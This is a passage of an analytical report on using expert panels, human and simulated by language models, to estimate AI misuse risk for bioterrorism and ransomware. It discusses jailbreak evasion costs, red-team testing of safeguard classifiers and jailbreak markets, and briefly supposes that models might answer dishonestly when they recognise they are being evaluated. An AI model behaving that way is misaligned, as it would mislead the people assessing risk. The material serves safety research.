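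Knowing both fields still leaves a gap. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's first pilot study, for which researchers invited 20 people chosen for knowing both cybersecurity and AI. The researchers told them that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts, in two separate groups, then estimated the chance if the criminals had an AI system whose hardest solvable task was a given puzzle from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They did this for five puzzles of increasing difficulty.

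On the fourth puzzle, the final answers were 60%, 55% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The higher group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited skills, so a system that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The lower group thought that real malware work involves many connected problems, and that success at isolated puzzles is weak evidence of being able to do it. Both groups knew what malware is and what AI can do. They disagreed about how well a puzzle score predicts an AI's usefulness to criminals, and nobody had the data to settle that. Adding experts to a panel improves its coverage only where someone has the relevant knowledge.

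### What a guess looks like in the result

The same pilot illustrates the third premise. Two people answered 60% on the fourth puzzle, so their answers count equally in the average. One explained that the puzzle required extensive code analysis under realistic constraints. The other found it very impressive, "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage."

The difference shows only in the column of written reasons, so a panel that collects reasons can identify some of its guesses, but not all. In the pilot, several experts left the column blank, and two others had misread the question, which the researchers discovered only by talking to them after the workshop.

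In principle, the ranges that experts give around their best guesses should also reveal a lack of knowledge, because experts who don't know should give wide ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* roughly checks this for SaferAI's later panel of nine cybersecurity experts. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of the ranges with the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group's average. An expert who consistently gave wider ranges when further from the average would score close to 1. The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The researchers note that a guess far from the average isn't necessarily wrong, but a modeller can't rely on wide ranges to identify poorly informed guesses. One expert even estimated a value with AI that was three times lower than the value provided for a world without it, although the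 exercise was about how much AI would add.

This problem arises for safeguards in the biorisk survey. When participants supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory, the specialists' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. Participants next supposed that AI companies would also keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and that the law would make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the two measures together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%.

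The institute's published breakdown does not show how many of the 46 specialists who gave this estimate knew anything about jailbreaks. It sorts them by their knowledge of biology. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, about a quarter in biosecurity only and about a sixth in laboratory research only. Most had a doctorate, typically in a branch of biology or in medicine. The organisers recruited some of the specialists from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so a few may well have understood AI safeguards. Still, such a panel could easily know a great deal about DNA screening and take the jailbreak protection on trust.

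The combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction in risk each expert attributes to each safeguard. A biosecurity specialist might attribute nearly all of it to screening and little to jailbreak protection. Another might assume that the protection works perfectly because the question says that companies have adopted it. Both could answer 0.4%. The 90% is therefore evidence that informed people think this kind of misuse is preventable, but weak evidence about how much any AI safeguard contributes.

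Neither of SaferAI's two cyber panels assessed a safeguard, although both included people who understood AI. SaferAI asked the pilot panel to estimate the chance that criminals succeed once they have access to the AI system's abilities, but not the chance that they get access. The later study also assumed complete access, either by circumventing the safeguards or by using a modified open model. The biology panel did assess a safeguard, but its members had no documented knowledge of how it works.

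### Three ways to divide the questions

An organiser who has found the right mixture of people still has to decide who answers what.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers everything | Each person's answers fit together | Many answers are guesses, and the workload is heavy |
| Each specialist answers only their own part | Someone knowledgeable stands behind each number | Definitions and assumptions may not match where the parts meet |
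| Forecasters question the specialists | Somebody tests the reasoning behind the numbers | Questions can expose missing knowledge but not supply it |

SaferAI has the same experts estimate every parameter of a model. Murray and colleagues explain that estimating some parameters helps an expert estimate the others. Their method of combining the answers also depends on each expert estimating every parameter. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's answers, calculates the risk, and repeats the process many times. It therefore never multiplies one expert's estimate of the number of attackers by another's estimate of the chance of success.

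For example, suppose a developer starts to require proof of identity, and two experts estimate the effect. Alice thinks the check will deter casual misusers and leave only the capable ones, so she expects 10 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success. Bob thinks it will deter nobody but slow everyone down, so he expects 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance. Both expect one successful attack a year, even though they disagree about how the safeguard works.

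Suppose Bob, who studies terrorism, answers only the question about attempts, and Alice, a biologist, answers only the question about success. The model multiplies 100 by 10% and predicts ten successful attacks. If they swap questions, it multiplies 10 by 1% and predicts one attack in ten years. Each expert has a coherent view, but neither result matches what either of them believes. Murray and colleagues warn of this when they discuss how finely to divide a risk model. Small, specific parameters are easier to estimate, but experts may imagine different mechanisms for each, and the combined answer may describe a situation that could not happen.

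Splitting the work also requires all the specialists to use the same definitions. In the pilot, cybersecurity experts in the same workshop asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve a puzzle every time or just once. Specialists who never meet would each fill in their own answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated SaferAI's ransomware questions with panels of language models and found that a single ambiguous line can have a large effect. The background sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but most of the simulated experts started from the product, $165,000. In a model that applies the 30% separately, this mistake would count it twice and reduce the expected loss per attack to $49,500.

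Combining estimates from different experts can give a wrong result even when the definitions are clear. Suppose red teamers find that 5% of novices get past a safeguard, and a biologist estimates that 1% of novices would succeed with unrestricted AI help. Multiplying the two figures gives 5 successes per 10,000 novices. But the 5% who get through are probably the most able and determined, and their chance of success might be 4%, which gives 20 per 10,000. The biologist needs to estimate the chance of success for the novices who get past the safeguard, and she can do that only if somebody tells her what they are like.

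Any pair of parameters could be linked in this way, so a model with *n* parameters has n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Five parameters have 10 possible links, and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper on open problems, observe that most current models assume the parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified.

Having every expert answer every question avoids much of this, but more of the answers are guesses. SaferAI's nine experts all worked in cybersecurity, but they had to estimate how many criminal groups would attack and how much money victims would lose, as well as the technical steps. Their answers varied much more on the numbers of attackers and attempts and on damage than on the probabilities of technical success. This could be because those questions were outside their field. But answers could vary in the same way even if the experts knew every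 parameter equally well, because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of attackers has no ceiling. The study's results can't show which explanation is right.

SaferAI adds questioning by superforecasters, who lead the discussion between the specialists' two rounds of estimates. This makes sense because superforecasters did better than specialists on the laboratory trial. A good questioner would have asked about the remark about not understanding the puzzle. But the study had only one human panel, so it could not measure how much the questioning improved the estimates. And if nobody in the discussion has ever tried to get past a classifier, questioning can only reveal that they lack this experience.

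Organisers can combine the designs. Specialists could brief the whole panel on the parameters they know. Everyone would then answer every question and mark each answer as knowledge or guesswork. The analyst would run the model twice, giving the guesses little weight the second time. If the two results are close, the gaps in coverage made little difference. If they are far apart, the organisers know which kind of expert to look for next. Participants only have to tick one extra box per question, but the method depends on them being honest about what they don't know.

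### Scarce people and restricted information

Recruiting the experts is itself difficult. For the pilot, 11 of the 20 invited experts accepted, but two dropped out beforehand and two more left halfway through. Another two were excluded because they had misread the question, so the estimates for the fourth puzzle came from five people. For the later study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The researchers call this a convenience sample, meaning that they took the people they could get, and nobody knows whether the other 34 would have answered differently.

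The workload helps explain the refusals. The ransomware model had ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason, and then take part in a second round. SaferAI reduced the work by leaving out steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time, but it still consulted human experts in this way for only one of its nine cyber models.

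Better-funded fields have run far larger expert studies. Lorenz and Fritz cite the American assessment of severe accidents at five nuclear plants, published in 1990, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. But a nuclear plant doesn't change much in that time. The biorisk survey was published in July 2025, three months after an AI system had passed a mark that most participants expected it to reach after 2030. Any AI panel that takes a year will have similar trouble keeping up.

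In biology, secrecy makes the shortage of experts worse. Anterola and colleagues list restricted access to information and small panels among the obstacles to a standard method of elicitation. They find no published exercise that covers the whole chain, estimates each stage, compares the estimates with a clear baseline, and is accepted by several AI companies. A consortium led by the safety organisation FAR.AI is working on one for the European Union, with SaferAI leading the risk modelling.

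Restricted information complicates elicitation even when the people who hold it are willing to take part. An official who knows of foiled plots from classified files may be able to give an estimate but not the reason for it. The other panel members can't examine the evidence, and if they defer to the official, they are relying on reputation. Developers' unpublished records of bans and jailbreaks raise the same problem. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which sensitive material goes to a limited group rather than to everyone or no one. A panel could let a few cleared members see the files and report how well the files support the official's estimate.

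### Panels played by language models

Because suitable people are rare, several groups have tried replacing them with language models. The researcher describes each expert, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and has the model answer in that role. The simulated experts can then read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers, as a human panel would. The approach is attractive for domain coverage because a language model was trained on published work from every field in the chain.

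SaferAI used five such characters, all played by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the parameters of all nine cyber models. On the ransomware model, where SaferAI could compare them with its human panel, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. These differences accumulated, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which makes no sense when that system can do everything the weaker one can.

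Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels of experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had a panel estimate it from the other systems' scores. Panels using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for taking the mean of the other scores. That is a good result, and newer models would probably do better. But filling a gap in a table of scores is much easier than estimating how long a classifier will delay a criminal, where there are no similar results to work from. The simulated experts were also overconfident, giving ranges that contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

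They also repeated SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of the higher human group by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. Agreement with human experts is therefore a weak reason to use the model here, since it depends on which experts are chosen.

Replacing five different simulated specialists with five identical simulated superforecasters moved the estimates by only 2 or 3 percentage points. In the ransomware study, estimates from different characters played by the same model were 2.4 points apart in the first round and 0.5 after discussion. Estimates from the same character played by different models were 4.8 points apart in the first round and 4.4 after discussion. A panel of five simulated specialists is thus much closer to one expert consulted five times than to five people who know different things. Using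 models from several companies adds more variety than inventing more characters, but none of the models will have access to classified files or a developer's private records.

Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which they call epistemic circularity. The estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. If language models share a mistaken belief about what language models can do, every simulated expert will repeat it, and the panel's agreement will look like confirmation. As models get better at recognising when people are evaluating AI, their answers might also stop being honest attempts at accuracy. There is no evidence that this happened in the studies above. But SaferAI's simulated experts did give lower estimates than its human experts of how much AI helps attackers, and a low estimate of this kind would need an outside check. Participants in the workshop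 still wanted to see the method tested, because human panels are so slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the two, and add that policymakers may trust human experts more even where simulated ones are equally accurate.

It is safer to use simulated experts to test the questions before putting them to people. The simulated experts revealed the ambiguity about ransom payments, and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Finding such a fault takes little time with a language model but can take a month with nine busy specialists.

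### Panel size and range of knowledge

Advice on elicitation gives fairly definite panel sizes. Hemming and colleagues, for example, recommend 10 to 20 people. Murray and colleagues split their pilot panel in two because members of a discussion group larger than about five tend not to get a full hearing. They also quote Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), who remark that studies of this type rarely have fewer than ten participants, but that researchers don't agree on what counts as a small panel. By these standards, SaferAI's panels were small and the biorisk survey was very large.

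Size can't make up for a missing field, however. Suppose the members of a panel estimate how many days a safeguard delays an attacker. Each person's error has two parts: a shared error *b*, which everyone makes because nobody on the panel knows the subject, and a personal error that varies from one member to the next with a standard deviation of *s*. If the personal errors are independent, the typical error of the average of *n* people is

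√(b² + s²/n)

If experts share an error of 2 days and their individual estimates have a further spread of 4 days, the average estimate of nine people is typically off by 2.4 days, and that of 46 people by 2.1. Adding more similar people can't bring the error below 2 days. To reduce the shared error, the group needs someone who has watched people try to get past the safeguard and can explain to the others what happened.

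A small panel can't include a specialist for every link, so organisers need to know which gaps would matter most. Jackson and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result changes. If a plausible change in the number of attackers barely affects the decision, the panel can manage without a terrorism specialist. If doubling the evasion cost would change the risk from unacceptable to acceptable, leaving out evasion experts would be a serious mistake.

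## Which experts suit which parameter

To find gaps in a panel, organisers need to know what kind of expert would fill them. That depends on the kind of attack, so this section follows two examples. In the first, a person working alone or with a few others tries to start an epidemic. In the second, a criminal gang breaks into small companies, locks their files and demands a ransom. Other panellists can still estimate a parameter that has a lead expert. Where everyone answers every question, as on the panels of Murray and colleagues, the lead expert can brief the others first.

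### How many people try, and for how long

The number of attempted biological attacks depends on how many people have the means and how many of them want to carry one out. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI estimates the two separately, for attacks by up to five people. He counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology who could afford the equipment, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others. These figures come from degree statistics and surveys of wealth, and a generalist forecaster could work them out about as well as a biologist.

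The share who would try in a given year is much harder to estimate. Databases of past terrorism contain about two people in 30 years who Righetti thinks might have chosen an epidemic weapon. He converts that to about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. He also makes an estimate by treating attempts as about as frequent as plots to assassinate American presidents, which gives about 0.1. Answers in the 2025 biorisk survey ran from about 0.01 to 100. With 20 million such graduates, the highest answer would mean 2,000 attempts a year, and Righetti suspects that some participants misread the question. He gives the historical comparisons more weight and settles on 0.03.

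Both forecasters and terrorism analysts can help estimate this parameter. Good forecasters are used to comparing a rare event with similar ones, but the public record is incomplete. It contains about eight American cases involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use ricin was more than ten a year, about 30 times as many. Forecasting skill can't replace the knowledge of an analyst who has seen the unpublished cases. Rates also change. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A terrorism analyst may understand what causes such a wave, and a forecaster can stop the panel from assuming that the latest one will last.

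Ransomware attacks are common enough to count, but each profession sees a different part of them. Security firms see the attempts that their products block, incident responders see the break-ins that companies call them in to handle, and insurers and police see the attacks that victims report. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists the gaps in the data: attackers publicise little except their successes, victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and there is little data on how many gangs exist or how often each one attacks. A forecaster can help reconcile the counts. The panel also needs a crime analyst to estimate how AI affects the number of gangs and how often each one attacks.

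Attackers' persistence also matters. For biological attacks, Righetti estimated it from case studies of bombings and other plots, the biorisk survey and, as a rough check, data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. His simple rule is that each doubling of the time required halves the number of people who keep going. By this rule, about a third of those who put in one month last three months, and 8% last a year. The case studies alone suggested that 5% to 45% of plotters last a year, while the survey's median was about 5%.

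Historians of terrorist plots should lead on this parameter, because the dates alone can mislead. Righetti cites research in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, but it's unclear how much of that time they spent working on an attack. A ransomware gang is more like a business, and presumably gives up on a target when it expects to lose money. Investigators who have read gangs' messages and traced their payments would know most about that. SaferAI's ransomware model includes only the number of gangs and how many attacks each makes a year, not persistence, so anyone applying the uplift model to ransomware would have to collect data on persistence first.

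### Chances of success, with and without AI

Laboratory scientists are the obvious people to ask how often a biological attacker would succeed without AI, but they disagree widely. Some whom Righetti interviewed thought that even someone with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their specialty, while others thought that most novices could do it with online resources. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance of success, but answers to the biorisk survey implied only about 11%.

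Before a scientist can estimate an attacker's chance of success, a terrorism analyst needs to estimate how long the attacker will keep trying. The median survey participant gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of succeeding after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combined with the estimates of persistence, these figures imply that 63% of successes would come from people who work at it for at least a year. Scientists who train beginners may be the best choice, because virologists predicted the novices' results badly in the Active Site trial.

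An attacker who could succeed in a well-run laboratory might still fail to obtain materials, set up a workplace or avoid the police. Righetti treats this as a separate parameter, and some experts know much more about it than others. The median specialist in the survey thought only about 10% of science graduates could get the necessary DNA, even if the law didn't require suppliers to screen orders. A large cluster gave far higher figures, and some cited private tests of the suppliers. One person who had run such a test might help a panel more than several more virologists would.

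The specialists and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's draft also spotted a problem with its structure. People who succeed at the laboratory work are probably unusually capable, so they should have a better than average chance of overcoming the practical obstacles. He raised the estimate for novices accordingly. (Anyone reusing his figures should be careful here. The adjusted chance for science graduates is 50% in the text and 26% in the table beside it, and the summary tables label the same parameter as the share of people who are caught.)

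For ransomware, the equivalent people are incident responders and penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems. SaferAI's cyber study divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and requires an estimate of the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. Data on individual steps is rare. Incident responders mostly see attacks that got far enough to be noticed, so they may overrate an attacker's chances at the early steps. Penetration testers also know about their own failed attempts, but they work with permission and don't have to fear arrest.

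Estimating success with an unsafeguarded AI requires someone who has watched people use one. In the laboratory trial, AI made it easier for novices to start tasks and helped them get further through the procedures, but it didn't raise the share who finished. Hong and colleagues also found that the AI users' confidence in its help fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the other group's confidence in AI grew. A virologist who has never seen a beginner follow a chatbot's advice would have little reason to expect these results. The trial's staff would know about them, but only for models from mid-2025, so the panel also needs someone who follows what newer models can do.

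A ransomware panel needs security specialists who use AI in their own work. SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for tricking employees into giving attackers access, so it had to extrapolate from hacking puzzles and tests on real software flaws. Forecasters probably add least here. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had the same doubt. Jackson and colleagues also note that ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

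### Evasion, bans and repairs

AI red teamers know most about evasion cost in both scenarios, but they need others to help interpret their results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on an improved version of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, describes a typical test. Red teamers looked for a single strategy that would work on eight harmful requests, and they reported how long it took them to develop. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many marks as an answer from the model without safeguards. Red teamers can't be expected to know whether an answer with half the marks would help an attacker, but a biologist or an intrusion specialist might.

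*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures evasion cost as the amount of money an attacker can expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works across a whole category of requests. It classes a safeguard as strong if that amount is above $5,000. The lone novice in the model by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000. Whether $5,000 would deter such a person depends on attackers' budgets and motives, so a terrorism analyst has to interpret even a precise measurement of evasion cost.

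The chance of detection and a ban is harder to measure from outside the company. Safeguard engineers have the records of suspicious requests and closed accounts, and fraud investigators know how easily people get new identities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is difficult to recognise a pattern of misuse across many requests without also flagging ordinary research. The company's records also omit the misusers it failed to notice, but it could estimate their number by planting test accounts. Suppose a company bans 200 real misusers in a year and also catches 30 of 40 red teamers who were secretly posing as misusers. Its detection rate is then about 75%, which implies about 267 real misusers, 67 of whom escaped. This estimate depends on how realistically the red teamers imitate misusers, so a threat specialist should help write their instructions. A ban would probably delay a lone novice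 longer than a gang that already buys stolen identities.

Repair time isn't one of the seven inputs of the uplift model, but Clymer and colleagues deal with it separately. Their hypothetical developer updates its safeguards against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and allows itself a month to correct a deployment that is becoming too risky. They simulated a jailbreak suddenly appearing that defeats the safeguards completely. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so the developer's one-month limit left enough time to correct the deployment.

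This parameter is the time before anyone notices a weakness plus the time the developer takes to repair it. Safeguard engineers know the repair times. People who follow the forums and black markets where jailbreaks are traded are more likely to know how long a weakness circulates unnoticed. A threat specialist has to say how much delay is tolerable, since months of laboratory work leave time for a repair, while a gang may need the model for only a few days. A forecaster would want to know how long the last ten repairs took, regardless of what the company promises in its policy. Successful jailbreaks may be too rare to provide much data, so Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variants of each one and giving them to different red teamers so the developer can test its repairs more often.

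### Damage per success

Virologists and epidemiologists would have to work together to estimate how likely a successful biological release is to kill many people. Righetti puts the chance of at least 10,000 deaths at 20%. In the biorisk survey, answers about whether a suitable pathogen design exists fell into two clusters, so an average would represent hardly anyone's view. Righetti gave the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with specialists.

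Epidemiologists can draw on centuries of natural outbreaks to estimate deaths once an epidemic takes hold. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4–1.1 million, so much of the average comes from a few extreme events. The survey's specialists thought such events were much less likely for a human-caused epidemic than the historical record implies. Some useful checks need no knowledge of disease. Righetti noticed that two of the historical studies measured deaths per year, so he converted their figures to deaths per epidemic by assuming that each epidemic lasts two years.

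Estimates of cyber damage depend on whose losses they include. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure combines surveys of victims with spending on security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Economists are best placed to explain the difference between these totals. Insurers have detailed claims showing the cost of individual ransomware attacks, but only from companies that bought insurance.

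### The assignments side by side

In the table below, P marks an assignment where a published study or worked-out method uses this kind of expert, or their data, for this parameter. R marks an assignment based on reasoning. The last column is based entirely on reasoning, although several published panels have included forecasters.

| Parameter | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | Ransomware against small companies | What a forecaster adds |
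|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Terrorism analysts (P), ideally with access to unpublished cases (R) | Police and security-firm analysts (P) | Comparisons with other rare crimes |
| Time and money invested | Historians of terrorist plots (P) | Investigators of criminal gangs (R) | Data on how long people persist at other things |
| Success without AI | Laboratory scientists (P), preferably ones who train beginners (R) | Cybersecurity specialists (P), including both incident responders and penetration testers (R) | Checks on how the steps depend on one another |
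| Success with unsafeguarded AI | Laboratory scientists (P), with staff from trials on novices (R) | Security specialists who know AI (P) | Questions about the reasoning, but little else |
| Evasion cost | AI red teamers, using requests written by threat specialists (P) | The same (P) | Allowance for small samples |
| Detection and ban | Red teamers who test identity checks (P), safeguard engineers and fraud investigators (R) | The same | Allowance for misuse that nobody noticed |
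| Time to patch | Safeguard engineers and people who watch jailbreak markets (R) | The same (R) | The record of past repairs |
| Damage per success | Epidemiologists (P) | Economists (P) and insurers (R) | Attention to extreme cases and to units |

The choice between specialists and forecasters may matter less than the table implies. When six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model, their estimates varied far more within each group than between the groups. Both groups' medians were close to his own figures, but this is weak confirmation because they had read his reasoning first. The specialists' fields ranged from unconventional weapons to biostatistics, and none had a listed role in AI safeguards. That was not a problem here because the exercise estimated risk before any safeguards, but it would be a mistake to use the same panel to judge a classifier.

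### What better knowledge of one parameter is worth

Few organisers can afford everyone in the table, so they need to know where better knowledge would help most. Take an invented example in which yearly harm is the product of four numbers: attempts, the chance of success, the share of attempts that the safeguard doesn't stop, and damage per success. Errors in such numbers are easiest to handle on a log-10 scale, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten and an error of 0.3 a factor of two. Suppose the typical errors are 0.5 for attempts, 0.4 for success, 0.3 for the share not stopped and 0.5 for damage. If they are independent, the typical error in the product is

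√(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.5²) = √0.75 = 0.87

which is a factor of about 7.3. Now suppose the organisers can afford one more expert, who would reduce a single error by 0.2.

| New expert | Error reduced | Total error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.87 | 7.3 |
| Terrorism analyst | Attempts, from 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.77 | 5.9 |
| AI red teamer | Share not stopped, from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.82 | 6.6 |

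The terrorism analyst helps twice as much as the other expert, although both improve the estimate of their own parameter by the same amount. The errors are squared before they are added, so it is best to reduce the largest ones first. But neither expert makes the total very accurate.

The invented errors are realistic in size. A 90% range covers about 3.29 standard deviations, so the typical error is the log-scale width of a published range divided by 3.29. For science graduates, Righetti's ranges give typical errors of about 0.6 for the share who would try, 0.5 for laboratory success and 0.3 for overcoming the practical obstacles. His range for deaths also gives about 0.6.

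SaferAI's cyber study gives an organiser with a limited budget less help in deciding which fields to leave off the panel. Across its nine models, the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total. However, simulated experts supplied most of those estimates, and they disagreed with one another less than SaferAI's human panel did.

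The ranking of experts changes if the developer only wants to know what percentage of the risk a safeguard removes. Attempts and damage then cancel, as they do in the uplift model. In this simple product the chance of success also cancels if the people who get through are no more capable than the rest, which leaves only the share not stopped. If the best guess for that share is 10%, an error of 0.3 means a range from 5% to 20%, so the safeguard removes between 80% and 95% of the risk. The AI red teamer narrows that to between 87% and 92%, while the terrorism analyst doesn't help.

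In the full uplift model, safeguards work by slowing people down, so the result still depends on the success curves and on how long attackers persist. In the earlier invented example, some novices quit after 60 days and others lasted 180. The safeguards remove 89% of the risk that AI adds if all the novices quit at 60 days, and 86% if they all last 180 days. Longer persistence barely changes the percentage, but it raises the remaining AI-caused deaths from 10 a year to 50. A developer choosing between two classifiers could therefore rely on AI red teamers and laboratory scientists, while a regulator applying a risk threshold or the gross disproportion test would also need terrorism analysts and epidemiologists.

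### Parameters without a natural expert

Some of the quantities that matter most to a safeguard's value don't fall within any one profession in the table. One is how long a novice persists after the AI starts refusing. The uplift model assumes that safeguards don't affect the total time people are willing to spend. A terrorism analyst knows how plotters react to setbacks in general, but probably not how they react to a chatbot's refusals. Suppose refusals make half of the 180-day novices in the example above quit at 60 days instead. Expected deaths from all attempts fall from 60 a year to 40. Since 30 deaths a year would have happened without AI, the deaths that AI adds fall from 30 to 10.

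Refusals could also have the opposite effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that safeguards did little to hold novices back. It also reports that refusals are often less effective than plausible but misleading answers, because a refusal is easy to recognise and may send a determined user elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum lists a similar experimental safeguard that secretly slows the system down or makes its answers worse, but this could badly mislead a legitimate researcher. Safeguard engineers can look up what users do after a refusal, but most of those users are probably harmless and may give up more easily than an attacker would. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which paid novices work on a long, harmless task with an AI that keeps refusing to help, and researchers record when they quit. A behavioural scientist would be the natural choice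 to run it, and none of the panels described so far is known to have included one.

Blocked users may also move to another model. Suppose a safeguard stops 80% of misusers, half of those switch to a rival's model, and that model is three-quarters as useful to them. The share of the risk removed is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.5

or 50% instead of 80%. The developer's engineers can't estimate this from their own records, where a user who has switched looks the same as one who has given up. People who test many companies' models, including ones that anyone can download and modify, can judge how useful the alternatives are. Criminologists have long studied whether offenders who are blocked in one place move to another, and they could estimate how many would switch. Anterola and colleagues note that AI companies themselves acknowledge the underlying problem, that one company's protections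 achieve less if others don't match them. A panel also has to agree beforehand whether it is estimating the risk from one company's model or the risk to the public, because switching matters only to the second.

The last difficulty is converting a skilled red teamer's hours into a novice's. Clymer and colleagues avoid the conversion by choosing red teamers who are better at evasion than any likely novice. If the experts take 40 hours, a novice should take at least as long, so using the experts' figure overstates the risk. Overstating it is safe for the public, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution of this kind raises false alarms and burdens companies needlessly. The problem is smaller for a ransomware gang, which may be able to hire someone as skilled as the red team.

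A novice doesn't have to discover a jailbreak if somebody else has published one or is selling it. Clymer and colleagues let their red teamers search the internet and buy jailbreaks for this reason. The panel therefore has to estimate separately for novices who find a working jailbreak and those who develop their own, instead of giving a single multiplier, such as novices taking ten times as long. Suppose 30% of novices find a working jailbreak within five hours, and the other 70% need 400 hours to develop their own. The average is about 280 hours, which looks like a strong safeguard, but nearly all the risk comes from the 30% who were hardly delayed. People who watch jailbreak markets can estimate how often working jailbreaks are available, and a test with real beginners would show how long the others take.

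## Conflict of interest, motivated reasoning and inside knowledge

Safeguard engineers may know better than anyone how often their company catches misusers and how fast it repairs a weakness. They also usually work for the company whose safeguard the panel is judging. To decide how much weight to give their estimates, an organiser has to distinguish between several things that people tend to group together as "bias".

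An expert has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from the estimate they are asked to give, since this might affect their answer. What they stand to gain or lose could be shares or salary, but also promotion, reputation or favours to friends. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, calls these secondary interests. Most of these interests are legitimate. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, which for a panel member is an accurate estimate. A conflict exists whether or not it affects the estimate, so pointing one out doesn't accuse the expert of anything.

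Motivated reasoning concerns how someone judges evidence. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes wanting to be right from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts that support it, and they don't notice that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted the opposite. But they still need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and without one they often have to accept the unwelcome answer. An engineer who has just watched a red team break through a safeguard in two hours is unlikely to convince herself that it takes 200, but she could more easily convince herself that few novices would think of trying.

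Deliberate misstatement means giving a number one doesn't believe while privately holding a different estimate. A person whose reasoning is motivated believes the number they give, so they would repeat it under oath.

Loyalty to their own work can also bias experts. An engineer who spent two years on a classifier may want it to be good even after she has left the company and sold her shares, so checking her shareholdings won't reveal this loyalty. Institutions disagree about whether to call it a conflict of interest. The National Academies list recognition for personal achievement among secondary interests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) says that federal law ties "conflict of interest" to money, but it also calls for experts to be free of any "appearance of a lack of impartiality", which need not involve money. The National Academies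 explain that most policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts people more.

Bias and conflict of interest can each occur without the other. An engineer with a large shareholding may still forecast accurately, for example by predicting that the next red team will need 40 hours when it needs 41. The virologists who forecast the Active Site trial had nothing obvious to gain from a high answer, yet they greatly overestimated how many novices would finish. An employee might even underrate her own safeguard for fear of seeming partial.

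Experts told they have a conflict of interest often reply that they should be judged on their record instead. The National Academies answer that outsiders can seldom establish anyone's motives, that most people affected by a decision can't tell whether it was sound, and that those who can may find out only after the damage is done. This answer is convincing for estimates of the number of attacks or the deaths they cause, because there are too few events to build a record on. It is weaker for estimates of the effort needed to evade safeguards and the time needed to repair them, because an engineer could build a record of predictions and results.

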